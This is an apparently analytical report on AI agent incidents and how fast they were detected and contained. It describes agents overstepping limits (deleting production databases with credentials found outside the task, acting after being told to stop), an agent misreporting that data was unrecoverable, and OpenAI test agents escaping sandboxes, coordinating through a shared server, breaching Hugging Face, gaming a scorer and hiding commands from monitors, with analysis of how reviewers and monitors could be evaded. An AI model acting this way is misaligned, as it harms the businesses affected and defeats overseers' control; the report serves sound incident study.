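The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The deletion erased the production database, which held the live data, along with the backups. "It took 9 seconds," Crane writes, referring only to the single request that deleted the volume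 and not to the search for the token.

Within ten minutes, Crane had publicly alerted Railway's chief executive on X. PocketOS restored its service from the newest backup he could recover, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. Railway had recovered it by Monday 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

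The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also lists the incident in its incident monitor. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary filed there under 27 April, refers to a "30-hour outage". However, 30 hours was how long Crane had been waiting for an answer when he wrote his post. The outage was shorter than the summary suggests, because his customers were by then working again on old data, but three months of data were still missing.

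### What Railway confirmed

Railway's account, in Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the central facts but differs from Crane's on two important points.

| Point | Crane, the founder | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | One request, with no confirmation step | Agrees; it took effect at once and had no undo |
| Token | Every Railway token has full authority | Four levels of access exist; this token had the broadest |
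| Backups | Deleted along with the volume | They looked unavailable to the customer, but Railway also keeps disaster backups off site |
| Timing | Nine seconds; over 30 hours without an answer | Gives neither figure |
| Recovery | A three-month-old backup, at the time of writing | All data recovered |

Both may be partly right about the token. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process didn't make it obvious which level to choose, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do.

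The agent could read a file containing a token it didn't need, the token gave access to production as well as staging, and Railway carried out the deletion request immediately. Changing any of these conditions would probably have prevented the loss, even if the agent had made the same choice. Crane puts most of the blame on Cursor and Railway, but PocketOS also made a mistake, though an easy one, by storing the token where the agent could read it.

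The third condition is the most instructive. When a person deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before destroying it. The agent used the API, the interface for other programs, where deletions had no delay. Crane noticed within minutes, so with the same delay he could have cancelled the deletion and lost nothing. Without it, PocketOS suffered a single-action loss, which quick detection could not reduce. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API as well.

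PocketOS was also fortunate that the agent deleted a whole volume rather than just the data inside the database. Another customer asked for the same rescue on Railway's help forum, in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after a command inside a database had wiped its contents. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway keeps safeguards against the loss of a whole volume. An agent that emptied the tables and left the disk in place could do just as much harm to a business, with less chance of recovery.

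Neither account records when anyone revoked the token, so the containment time is unknown even for this well-documented case. By Railway's description, the token gave access to everything in the account, so the agent, or anyone else who found the file, could have used it again after the database was gone. Abdelwahab remarks that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going, though neither he nor Crane describes any further damage.

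### The agent's "confession" and a false report at Replit

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated the principles it was given. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as proof that the agent knew the rules and ignored them. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to be skeptical of the details because some of them came from the chatbot itself.

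The caution is justified because a language model asked why it broke a rule generates a plausible answer from the conversation so far. That conversation probably contained the rules and the deletion command, so the agent could describe both accurately without a reliable record of what had led to the command. Nobody can check its statement that it "guessed". The agent also quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so the agent broke the spirit of that rule but not its wording.

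The agent used a credential created for another purpose, and Railway agrees that nobody told it to delete a database. These facts don't depend on the explanation, and they make the incident a scope violation whether or not the agent mistook production for staging. To find out more, an investigator would need the text and commands the agent produced before the deletion.

An earlier case shows how an agent's account of its own actions can mislead the person trying to undo the damage. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). The agent deleted the production database anyway. In a post from 18 July, reproduced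 in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Lemkin says this happened "yesterday", which dates the deletion to 17 July.

The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked, according to another of his 18 July posts, which LatestLY reproduces. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The second seems more likely, since SaaStr later wrote that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

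Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July and called it "unacceptable", NDTV reports. The damage was modest. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was a demonstration, although it held real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. Replit used one database for previews, testing and production, so an agent doing development work could always reach live data. Within days, Replit began separating development from production. Nine months later, PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but a single token let the agent get past it.

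### The disputed outage at Amazon Web Services

In mid-December 2025, an AWS service called Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working in one region. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report, attributes the 13-hour interruption to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. Four unnamed people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A second person would normally have had to approve such a change, but the engineers hadn't required this.

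Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) that was broader than intended. It wrote that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon did not deny that Kiro was involved. It gave no duration, so the 13-hour figure comes only from the newspaper's sources.

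The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. The misconfigured role allowed Kiro to delete the environment, but Kiro still chose to do it. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same, but a cautious one might well have looked for a smaller fix first. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the access controls. Some of the employees who spoke to Rosner-Uddin doubted the value of AI tools, and may have been inclined to blame Kiro.

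Employees also said that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators, with the same permissions. This is the same impersonation problem as in the refund example, but it affects access rather than record-keeping. An engineer may have broad permissions because colleagues trust their judgement, but the agent gets those permissions without having earned that trust.

Rosner-Uddin reports a second outage involving a different Amazon AI tool. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". After GeekWire covered the dispute, an AWS spokesperson clarified that the second event was elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon therefore seems to accept that the event happened but dispute where.

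The 13 hours covers the whole interruption, including repair, so it doesn't show how long detection took. The team might have noticed the missing environment within a minute and spent the rest of the time rebuilding it. It isn't clear from any of the accounts when anyone noticed, or whether Kiro was still running by then.

### Advice that a person carried out at Meta

According to The Information, which saw an internal incident report, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum in March 2026, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. This was its only reported unauthorised action.

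Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports that the employee who had asked the question then followed the advice. For nearly two hours, engineers could see internal company and user data they were not authorized to see. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level. The company confirmed the incident but said nobody had mishandled user data.

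Headlines about a "rogue" agent exposing data therefore omit that a person made the change that opened the access. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* notes that the post was labeled as AI-generated, so the employee had at least some warning. According to Privacy Guides, an employee told The Information that other security issues had made the incident more severe. The agent's advice was one cause among several, and how much it contributed is hard to judge without knowing what the advice was.

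An agent that can only post on a forum can still expose user data if a reader with more access follows its advice. Asking a person to carry out each step isn't a reliable safeguard if that person trusts the agent's answer. At Meta, the person who acted wasn't the one supervising the agent.

Amazon described a similar incident in its retail business the same month. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, which contributed to one of several outages. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. As with Kiro, this explains the extent of the damage better than the mistake itself.

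The two hours at Meta are how long the data was exposed. The exposure window as defined earlier would start sooner, with the agent's unauthorised post. The public accounts omit how long the post was up before the employee acted on it, who noticed the problem, and how Meta closed the access.

Stopping an agent can be harder than noticing what it is doing. The Decoder also describes a February case in which Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, said an agent called OpenClaw had deleted emails against clear instructions and ignored her commands to stop. Crane reports that a Cursor user told the agent not to run anything, and that the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. He says a Cursor employee admitted to a critical bug. Detection was immediate in both cases, but typed instructions didn't stop the agents. Users who can only type instructions to an agent need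 another way to stop it, such as ending the program or revoking its credentials.

### When outsiders use an agent's access

The cases described so far involved no attacker. Outsiders can also use an agent's access, either by changing what the agent does or by stealing its credentials and using them directly.

The first incident involved Amazon's Q Developer, a coding assistant, in July 2025. McLaughlin reports in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* that a hacker added malicious code that told the assistant to delete data from customers' computers. This is the compromised-package threat described earlier, and customers could have protected themselves mainly by limiting what the assistant could delete.

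The second incident affected users of Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that connected Drift to customers' accounts at Salesforce, a service for sales and support records. Google's threat intelligence group found that attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from these accounts from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the theft began. Salesloft later traced the original entry to its GitHub account, which the attackers could access between March and June.

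The exposure window was at most 12 days for a Drift customer, but at least two months, and perhaps more than five, for Salesloft, because the intruders had been inside Salesloft's systems well before they used the tokens.

The attackers stole the Drift agent's tokens and used them to make their own requests. The agent itself did not misbehave, so a monitor that read its prompts and replies would have found nothing unusual. To Salesforce, the requests looked like a connected application reading records it had permission to read. The attackers then searched the stolen support records for passwords and cloud keys, which could have given them access to other systems. A steady leak can become a compounding one in this way, and revoking the Drift tokens would not have cancelled any other keys found in the stolen data.

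### How long each stage took

The table uses the stages from the start of the report. "Not published" means that the public accounts described here give no usable time.

| Incident | Time to harm | Time to detection | Time to containment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Nine seconds, according to Crane | Within about ten minutes | Not published | Data recovered by 27 April |
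| Replit, July 2025 | Not published | By the next day | Not published | Data recovered by the next day; about 100 hours of work lost |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Not published | Not published | Not published | 13-hour interruption, according to Rosner-Uddin |
| Meta, March 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published separately; the data was exposed for nearly two hours | Meta says nobody mishandled user data |
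| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Data theft began by 8 August | No later than 20 August | 12 days from the first theft to revocation | Attackers kept copies of the data |

Only Salesloft Drift has a published date for revoking credentials, perhaps because hundreds of affected companies needed to know when the theft had stopped. When a company's own agent misbehaves, nobody outside has the same need, and the staff may not have recorded the time.

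The people using the agents at PocketOS and Replit noticed the damage quickly because a missing database is hard to overlook. Neither account mentions a security alert. These incidents are weak evidence of how soon a company would notice an agent that reads the wrong records but deletes nothing. Salesloft Drift is closer to that situation, and detection took days.

### What the public cases leave out

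Deletions are probably overrepresented among public cases because they are easy to notice and make a good story. This could make detection look much faster than it is. Suppose 100 incidents consist of 20 deletions, which companies notice after ten minutes, and 80 cases of unauthorised reading, which they notice after ten days. If half of the deletions become public but only one in 20 of the reading cases does, the public record will contain ten deletions and four reading cases. Its median detection time will be ten minutes, while the true median is ten days. Including incidents that nobody ever notices would make the true figure worse.

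Failures that companies catch early are also missing from the public record. If the PocketOS agent had used a route with a 48-hour delay, Crane would have cancelled the deletion and probably not written about it. The record therefore can't show how often narrow tokens, delayed deletions or approval steps work. Like the surveys, these five cases lack a denominator, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

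Whether a case is counted as an AI incident can depend on who writes it up. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents" in its retail business. According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference to AI before a meeting to discuss the outages. The deletion may have been a correction, since Amazon says only one of the outages involved an AI tool, or an attempt to avoid embarrassment.

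Incident databases can't fully correct for this because they rely on the same reports. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) states that AWS had at least two outages after Kiro made unauthorised changes. Amazon disputes that the second took place at AWS, and Rosner-Uddin's sources linked it to a different tool. It is also unclear whether Kiro's changes in December were unauthorised, since the engineers had allowed it to act. The OECD's entry on the PocketOS deletion dates it to 27 April, while the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing correctly gives 24 April. A three-day error hardly affects a count of incidents per year, but it is too large for measuring detection time in hours.

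## Incidents in which AI developers' test agents entered other organisations

The best-documented intrusions by AI agents came from AI developers' own tests. Developers give new models difficult tasks in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from other systems. In 2026, several developers found that agents had got out of their tests and into other organisations' systems. The largest known case is the July intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators have published accounts of it, so readers can compare what staff knew on a given day with what they did about it.

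### What OpenAI's staff saw before the intrusion

OpenAI's test agents were not supposed to have free access to the internet, but many could install software through an internal package server, which kept copies of common programs and had a connection to the outside. Many tests shared this server and a single credential for it, so agents that were meant to work separately could leave files for each other.

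According to OpenAI's August technical report, the incident began with ordinary tasks. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. It tried to get online through the package server and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for another task left a note asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and replied, using the server as a message board.

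By 26 May, agents had got the server to fetch material from the internet for them. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission. OpenAI doesn't describe any decision that followed.

ExploitGym tests how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. On 26 June, agents in the test gave themselves administrator rights on the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server to post messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

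This advice is easier to understand given that the agents had been told to attack software. Such a test normally produces signs of an attack, so an alert during it looks like a false alarm. However, the responders had also learned about the message board and the route to other machines, neither of which was part of the test.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the package server made it unavailable. Responders investigated on 5 July and found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt server with the known flaws blocked. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again.

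The repair had blocked particular routes, but the agents still had a reason to look for others. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained one of the models while the earlier message board was in use, and found afterwards that training had rewarded some agents for probing their surroundings.

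OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board, or didn't grasp its significance, when they dealt with the outage. OpenAI's responders had identified the board eight days earlier.

### Two and a half days at Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym from 8 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed count of those involved. Two of the three researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 3.5% joined the attack.

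Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to the summary Schneier quotes. Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked. Agents had already found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had produced them. Either way, they were after material that an ordinary criminal would probably ignore. A company that monitors only its payment systems and customer records could miss an intruder like this.

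On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, and at 16:07 they ran their first confirmed command there. They gained administrator access that night, as described earlier.

In the roughly 17,600 actions counted earlier, the agents ran code on 41 production workers (the machines that process datasets) and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face says the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to the tests.

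Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that the agents made every destructive request to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. The agents did alter a private code repository, but nobody merged the change into released software. They had also caused an outage at OpenAI, apparently without intending to.

### How Hugging Face noticed

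Hugging Face found the intrusion with help from a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate possible threats from the daily noise in security records. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the compromise by correlating several of these signals. One success doesn't show how reliable the system is, and the disclosure gives no false alarm rate.

Dubach reports that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI's timeline shows agents still copying data at 00:54 UTC that day, so they had access to production credentials for at least 44 hours. The disclosure doesn't include when the first alert fired or when somebody read it, so this period can't be divided into detection latency and containment time.

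Hugging Face says the intruder spread through its systems over a weekend. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. At least one useful signal probably went unanswered until someone came back to work, which would explain some of the delay, though Hugging Face doesn't say so.

It is also hard to tell how much harm the company prevented by cutting off access. According to noze's figures, daily actions had already fallen from their peak on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but could not establish why. Part of the attack may therefore have stopped for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face's defences. But the remaining agents were still copying source code, so stopping them probably limited the losses.

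Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used an openly available model on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. The company advises others to have such a model ready. Having one ready matters most when the analysis has to show which credentials to revoke, because any delay then lengthens the exposure window.

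### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent system had carried it out but did not know whose system it was. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a separate alert from OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around the package server, where agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, taken control of an underlying machine and created another administrator account.

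Some of these agents used a signing key that earlier agents had left in storage. The key let them issue themselves new administrator credentials, so deleting an account would not have kept them out for long. To contain an agent, responders may need to replace the keys that create credentials as well as revoke the credentials.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

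The shutdown took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on the internal model's family was shut down, but OpenAI then found another version and stopped it on 29 July.

### Failures to see and failures to act

The table sets out OpenAI's main chances to intervene. The last column is a judgement based on the published accounts.

| Date | What staff could see | What they did | What went wrong |
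|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board and going online without permission | OpenAI describes no response | Someone saw it, but the tests continued |
| 27 June | A network scan, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents | Let the run continue | They saw it but did not stop it |
| 5 July | An unauthorised administrator account on the package server | Shut down and rebuilt the server; resumed tests on 7 July | They acted, but did not see how the earlier signs fitted together |
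| 8–18 July | OpenAI's timeline lists no alert | Nothing | They did not see the agents' activity |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | Asked about OpenAI's own data | They did not see the connection |
| 19 July | An alert about attacks on OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the runs five and a half hours later | They acted, but too slowly to prevent further access |

The best chance to prevent the intrusion was probably the alert on 27 June, two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. If staff had stopped the run and investigated the message board, they might have fixed the impossible tasks and the shared credentials that kept the problem going. A faster alert in July would have left them much less time.

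As in the retailer's incident, the detection time depends on which event counts as detection. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert within a day after the agents took administrator rights on 26 June, but responders didn't treat the activity as a security incident until 5 July, 40 days after agents first got online through the package server.

Hindsight makes the early signals look clearer than they were. OpenAI's on-call staff may have dealt correctly with many other alerts from cyber tests, but OpenAI doesn't say how many there were. The company acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

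### When other test incidents came to light

Detection and disclosure are easy to confuse because the public often learns of both at once. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days after containing it, and OpenAI went public a day after linking it to its agents. But it took much longer for the public to learn that OpenAI's agents had already used exposed credentials on Hugging Face's website on 26 May, in what OpenAI considers an unrelated episode.

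One of OpenAI's agents accessed a Medicare portal, part of a public health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government concerned on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took 44 to 74 days to find out and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first delay. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists foreign government databases of sensitive health information among the systems that OpenAI's agents accessed or attacked.

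Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The announcement came three to four months after the earliest test. Anthropic took at most that long to notice, and it may have known for some time before the announcement. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also found its AI systems hacking into places they shouldn't have, but gives no dates.

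On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and used an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If that is right, nearly all of the time between the escape and the intervention came after detection. OpenAI had reported the incident by 25 September and said it would pause most other work that let its most capable models use tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

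| Case | Earliest known access | Developer found out | Affected party or public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face production systems | 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face detected it by 13 July; public from 16 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Government told on 10 September |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Public from 30 July |
| OpenAI's training run | 20 September | Within minutes, California alleges | Public by 25 September |

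Like the public cases in the previous section, these incidents are too selective a sample to give an average detection time. They suggest that developers can take weeks to notice when an agent's activity affects someone else's systems but breaks nothing in their own. The September incident took much less time to detect, but it is a single, much simpler case.

A report from October describes an attempt, with no known breach. The AI company Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. This adds to the evidence that the problem affects more than one developer's models, but it doesn't show how long an escape would go undetected.

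### Official inquiries and undisclosed incidents

Politicians have focused on OpenAI's decisions as much as on its monitoring. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October. He said it was reckless of OpenAI to continue testing after detecting the behaviour. That criticism most obviously applies to the decisions of 27 June and 7 July.

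A group of 15 states has also demanded information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July. This is misleading, since OpenAI says the model that did most of the damage was an internal research model never intended for release.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing the company of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped, and of misleading the public about its safeguards. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified.

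California also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that the company had made only 27 such incidents public when the state sued. About two thirds of the incidents OpenAI knew of were therefore missing from the public record. Many of the incidents may have been minor, and not all of them were necessarily successful attacks.

The complaint states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned that it had lost control only after hearing from Hugging Face. OpenAI's timeline is slightly more favourable to the company, because the investigation began with OpenAI's own alert on 19 July. But that alert concerned other activity, and OpenAI made the link to the July intrusion only with Hugging Face's help.

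### Would the safeguards on commercial products have worked?

OpenAI says the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. It had turned several of them off for ExploitGym to measure the models' full hacking ability. If the claim is right, companies that use the same models with those safeguards face a much lower risk. The kind of evidence for the claim varies by safeguard.

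OpenAI's products include classifiers, separate filters that look for dangerous requests and replies. Its tests indicate that these would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym. This is plausible, but the assigned work was itself hacking, so the classifiers would also have flagged an agent that followed the rules. They would be less likely to flag a request to complete a spreadsheet, which is how the May incident began, though they might have flagged the agent's later attempt to attack the package server.

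A test that OpenAI built after the incident provides more relevant evidence. It measures how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such attacks could drop to less than 1% of the original when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI supplies with Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs or the original rate, and "can drop" may describe the best result rather than the typical one.

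A hundredfold reduction would be very valuable, but might not be enough at this scale. If the number of attacking agents had fallen in proportion, seven of the 700 would have remained, and one agent was enough to find the 14 user credentials. However, seven agents would have had far less help from each other and might have made no progress.

Codex also offers automatic review, in which another model checks actions that need elevated permissions and either blocks them or asks the user. OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. If an attack took five dangerous steps and the reviewer caught each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would get past it in about 0.03% of attempts. But if 700 agents each tried once, the chance that at least one succeeded would still be about 20%.

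The independence assumption may be too generous, because agents facing the same reviewer would probably share any method that worked. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the records they evaluated contained successful attempts to disguise which commands an agent had run, though all were on a small scale. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may be compatible, but a reviewer's judgement is only useful if the reviewer sees the real command.

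OpenAI ran these experiments itself, after the fact, and the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation did not include checking the claims in OpenAI's report. Replaying a finished record can't show what an agent would have done after being blocked. Independent tests of agents with and without safeguards, such as those by the UK AI Security Institute, are a better guide to that.

OpenAI also says that its new monitoring system, which reads an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new kind of misbehaviour, because OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying this incident.

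A page also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody did on 27 June. OpenAI now expects teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The rule is sensible, but staff who think a suspicious action is part of the test may still conclude that the alert is false.

### What applies to ordinary companies

Few companies run anything like ExploitGym. OpenAI had removed safeguards, told the agents to hack and given some of them far more computing effort than its customers can buy. The main model was also trained to be unusually persistent. The speed and scale of the attack are therefore a poor guide to what a customer-service or coding agent would do.

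The commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with reduced safeguards, so the incident was not limited to one experimental model. One of its agents repeated a known method for running code on a Hugging Face machine, but Hugging Face's access controls blocked its attempts to go further. This is a small piece of evidence that narrow permissions can stop an agent after it has broken in.

The trigger is likely to be familiar to ordinary companies. An agent with a missing file, a broken connection or an expired password may look for another way to finish its task, as the PocketOS agent did when its credential didn't match and it searched for another token. A company could reduce this risk by giving agents an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible, and by having a person check repeated failed attempts.

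Shared infrastructure is another common weakness. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but used the same package server with the same credential, so they were less isolated than they appeared. A company may have the same problem if its agents share a file store, a ticket queue or a service account. Such a company should test whether one agent can leave a message for another, even if it never intended them to communicate.

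Companies may also be in Hugging Face's position. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists signs that an intruder is an AI agent, including many parallel actions, repeated attempts and invented details in logs. These signs could help a company recognise an outside attack, but they are less useful for judging its own agents, which may normally work in parallel and repeat themselves. The post-mortem also recommends replacing credentials in bulk after an attack. A company can do this quickly only if it already knows where its credentials are and what will stop working when they change.

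## Security assurances compared with test results

A company that buys an AI agent can seldom examine it as closely as investigators examined OpenAI's test agents. Its CISO usually relies instead on audit reports, certificates, vendors' statements about guardrails (checks meant to stop a model from doing harm) and the reports that AI developers publish with new models. These documents mostly describe the supplier or the model. Few cover the customer's data, tools and instructions, even though the harm an agent can do depends on them.

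### What a CISO is offered

A SOC 2 Type II report gives an independent auditor's opinion on whether a supplier's security controls worked over a stated period, often a year. The auditor might check that departing staff lose their accounts and that somebody reviews alerts. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001 is its counterpart for AI. Fini, a company that sells customer-service agents, explains in its glossary that SOC 2 and ISO 42001 apply to the organisation that builds an agent and cover the agent itself only indirectly.

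AIUC-1 certifies the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls and repeats the technical tests every quarter between yearly audits, according to Zeltser. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, claims that no other certification for agents requires both a review of production code, configuration and logs and testing with thousands of adversarial prompts. That would be far more relevant to an agent's behaviour than an ISO audit. But Sensiba earns money from these audits, and the number of prompts means little without the number that succeeded. arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that the standard is the commercial initiative of a single small company.

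Sensiba says an AIUC-1 audit begins by defining which product or agent the auditor will assess. If a supplier applies for the certificate, the auditor will probably test the supplier's standard set-up. For the retailer's refund agent, this test would leave out the £50 limit, the customer database and the instruction to close every ticket within an hour, which together caused the overreach in the earlier example. The retailer could apply for a certificate for its own agent. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that certification takes five to ten weeks for an organisation that already has AI governance in place.

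Vendors' statements about guardrails vary the most. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft has developed an approach to "deterministically prevent" prompt injection from outside material. It also reports that a 1% attack success rate in Anthropic's tests still represents "meaningful risk". Microsoft is describing a design, which helps only customers whose agents use it.

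System cards are long reports in which developers describe a new model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers evaluations the company ran before release. Developers may invite outsiders to run some of the tests, and developers sometimes revise the results. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and amended it on three dates that month.

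| Assurance | What it covers | Who checks it | How often | Tests the agent in the customer's setting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | A supplier's security controls | Independent auditor | Usually yearly | No |
| ISO 27001 or 42001 | How a company manages security or AI risks | Accredited certification body | Usually a yearly check, with a full audit every three years | No |
| AIUC-1 | An agent and the team operating it | Accredited auditor | Yearly, with technical tests each quarter | Only if the audit's scope includes that setting |
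| Guardrail statement | Whatever the vendor chooses | Often only the vendor | No fixed schedule | Rarely |
| System card | A model, and sometimes the developer's own agent | The developer, with outside testers for some parts | At release, with occasional amendments | No |

### The rules companies apply to agents

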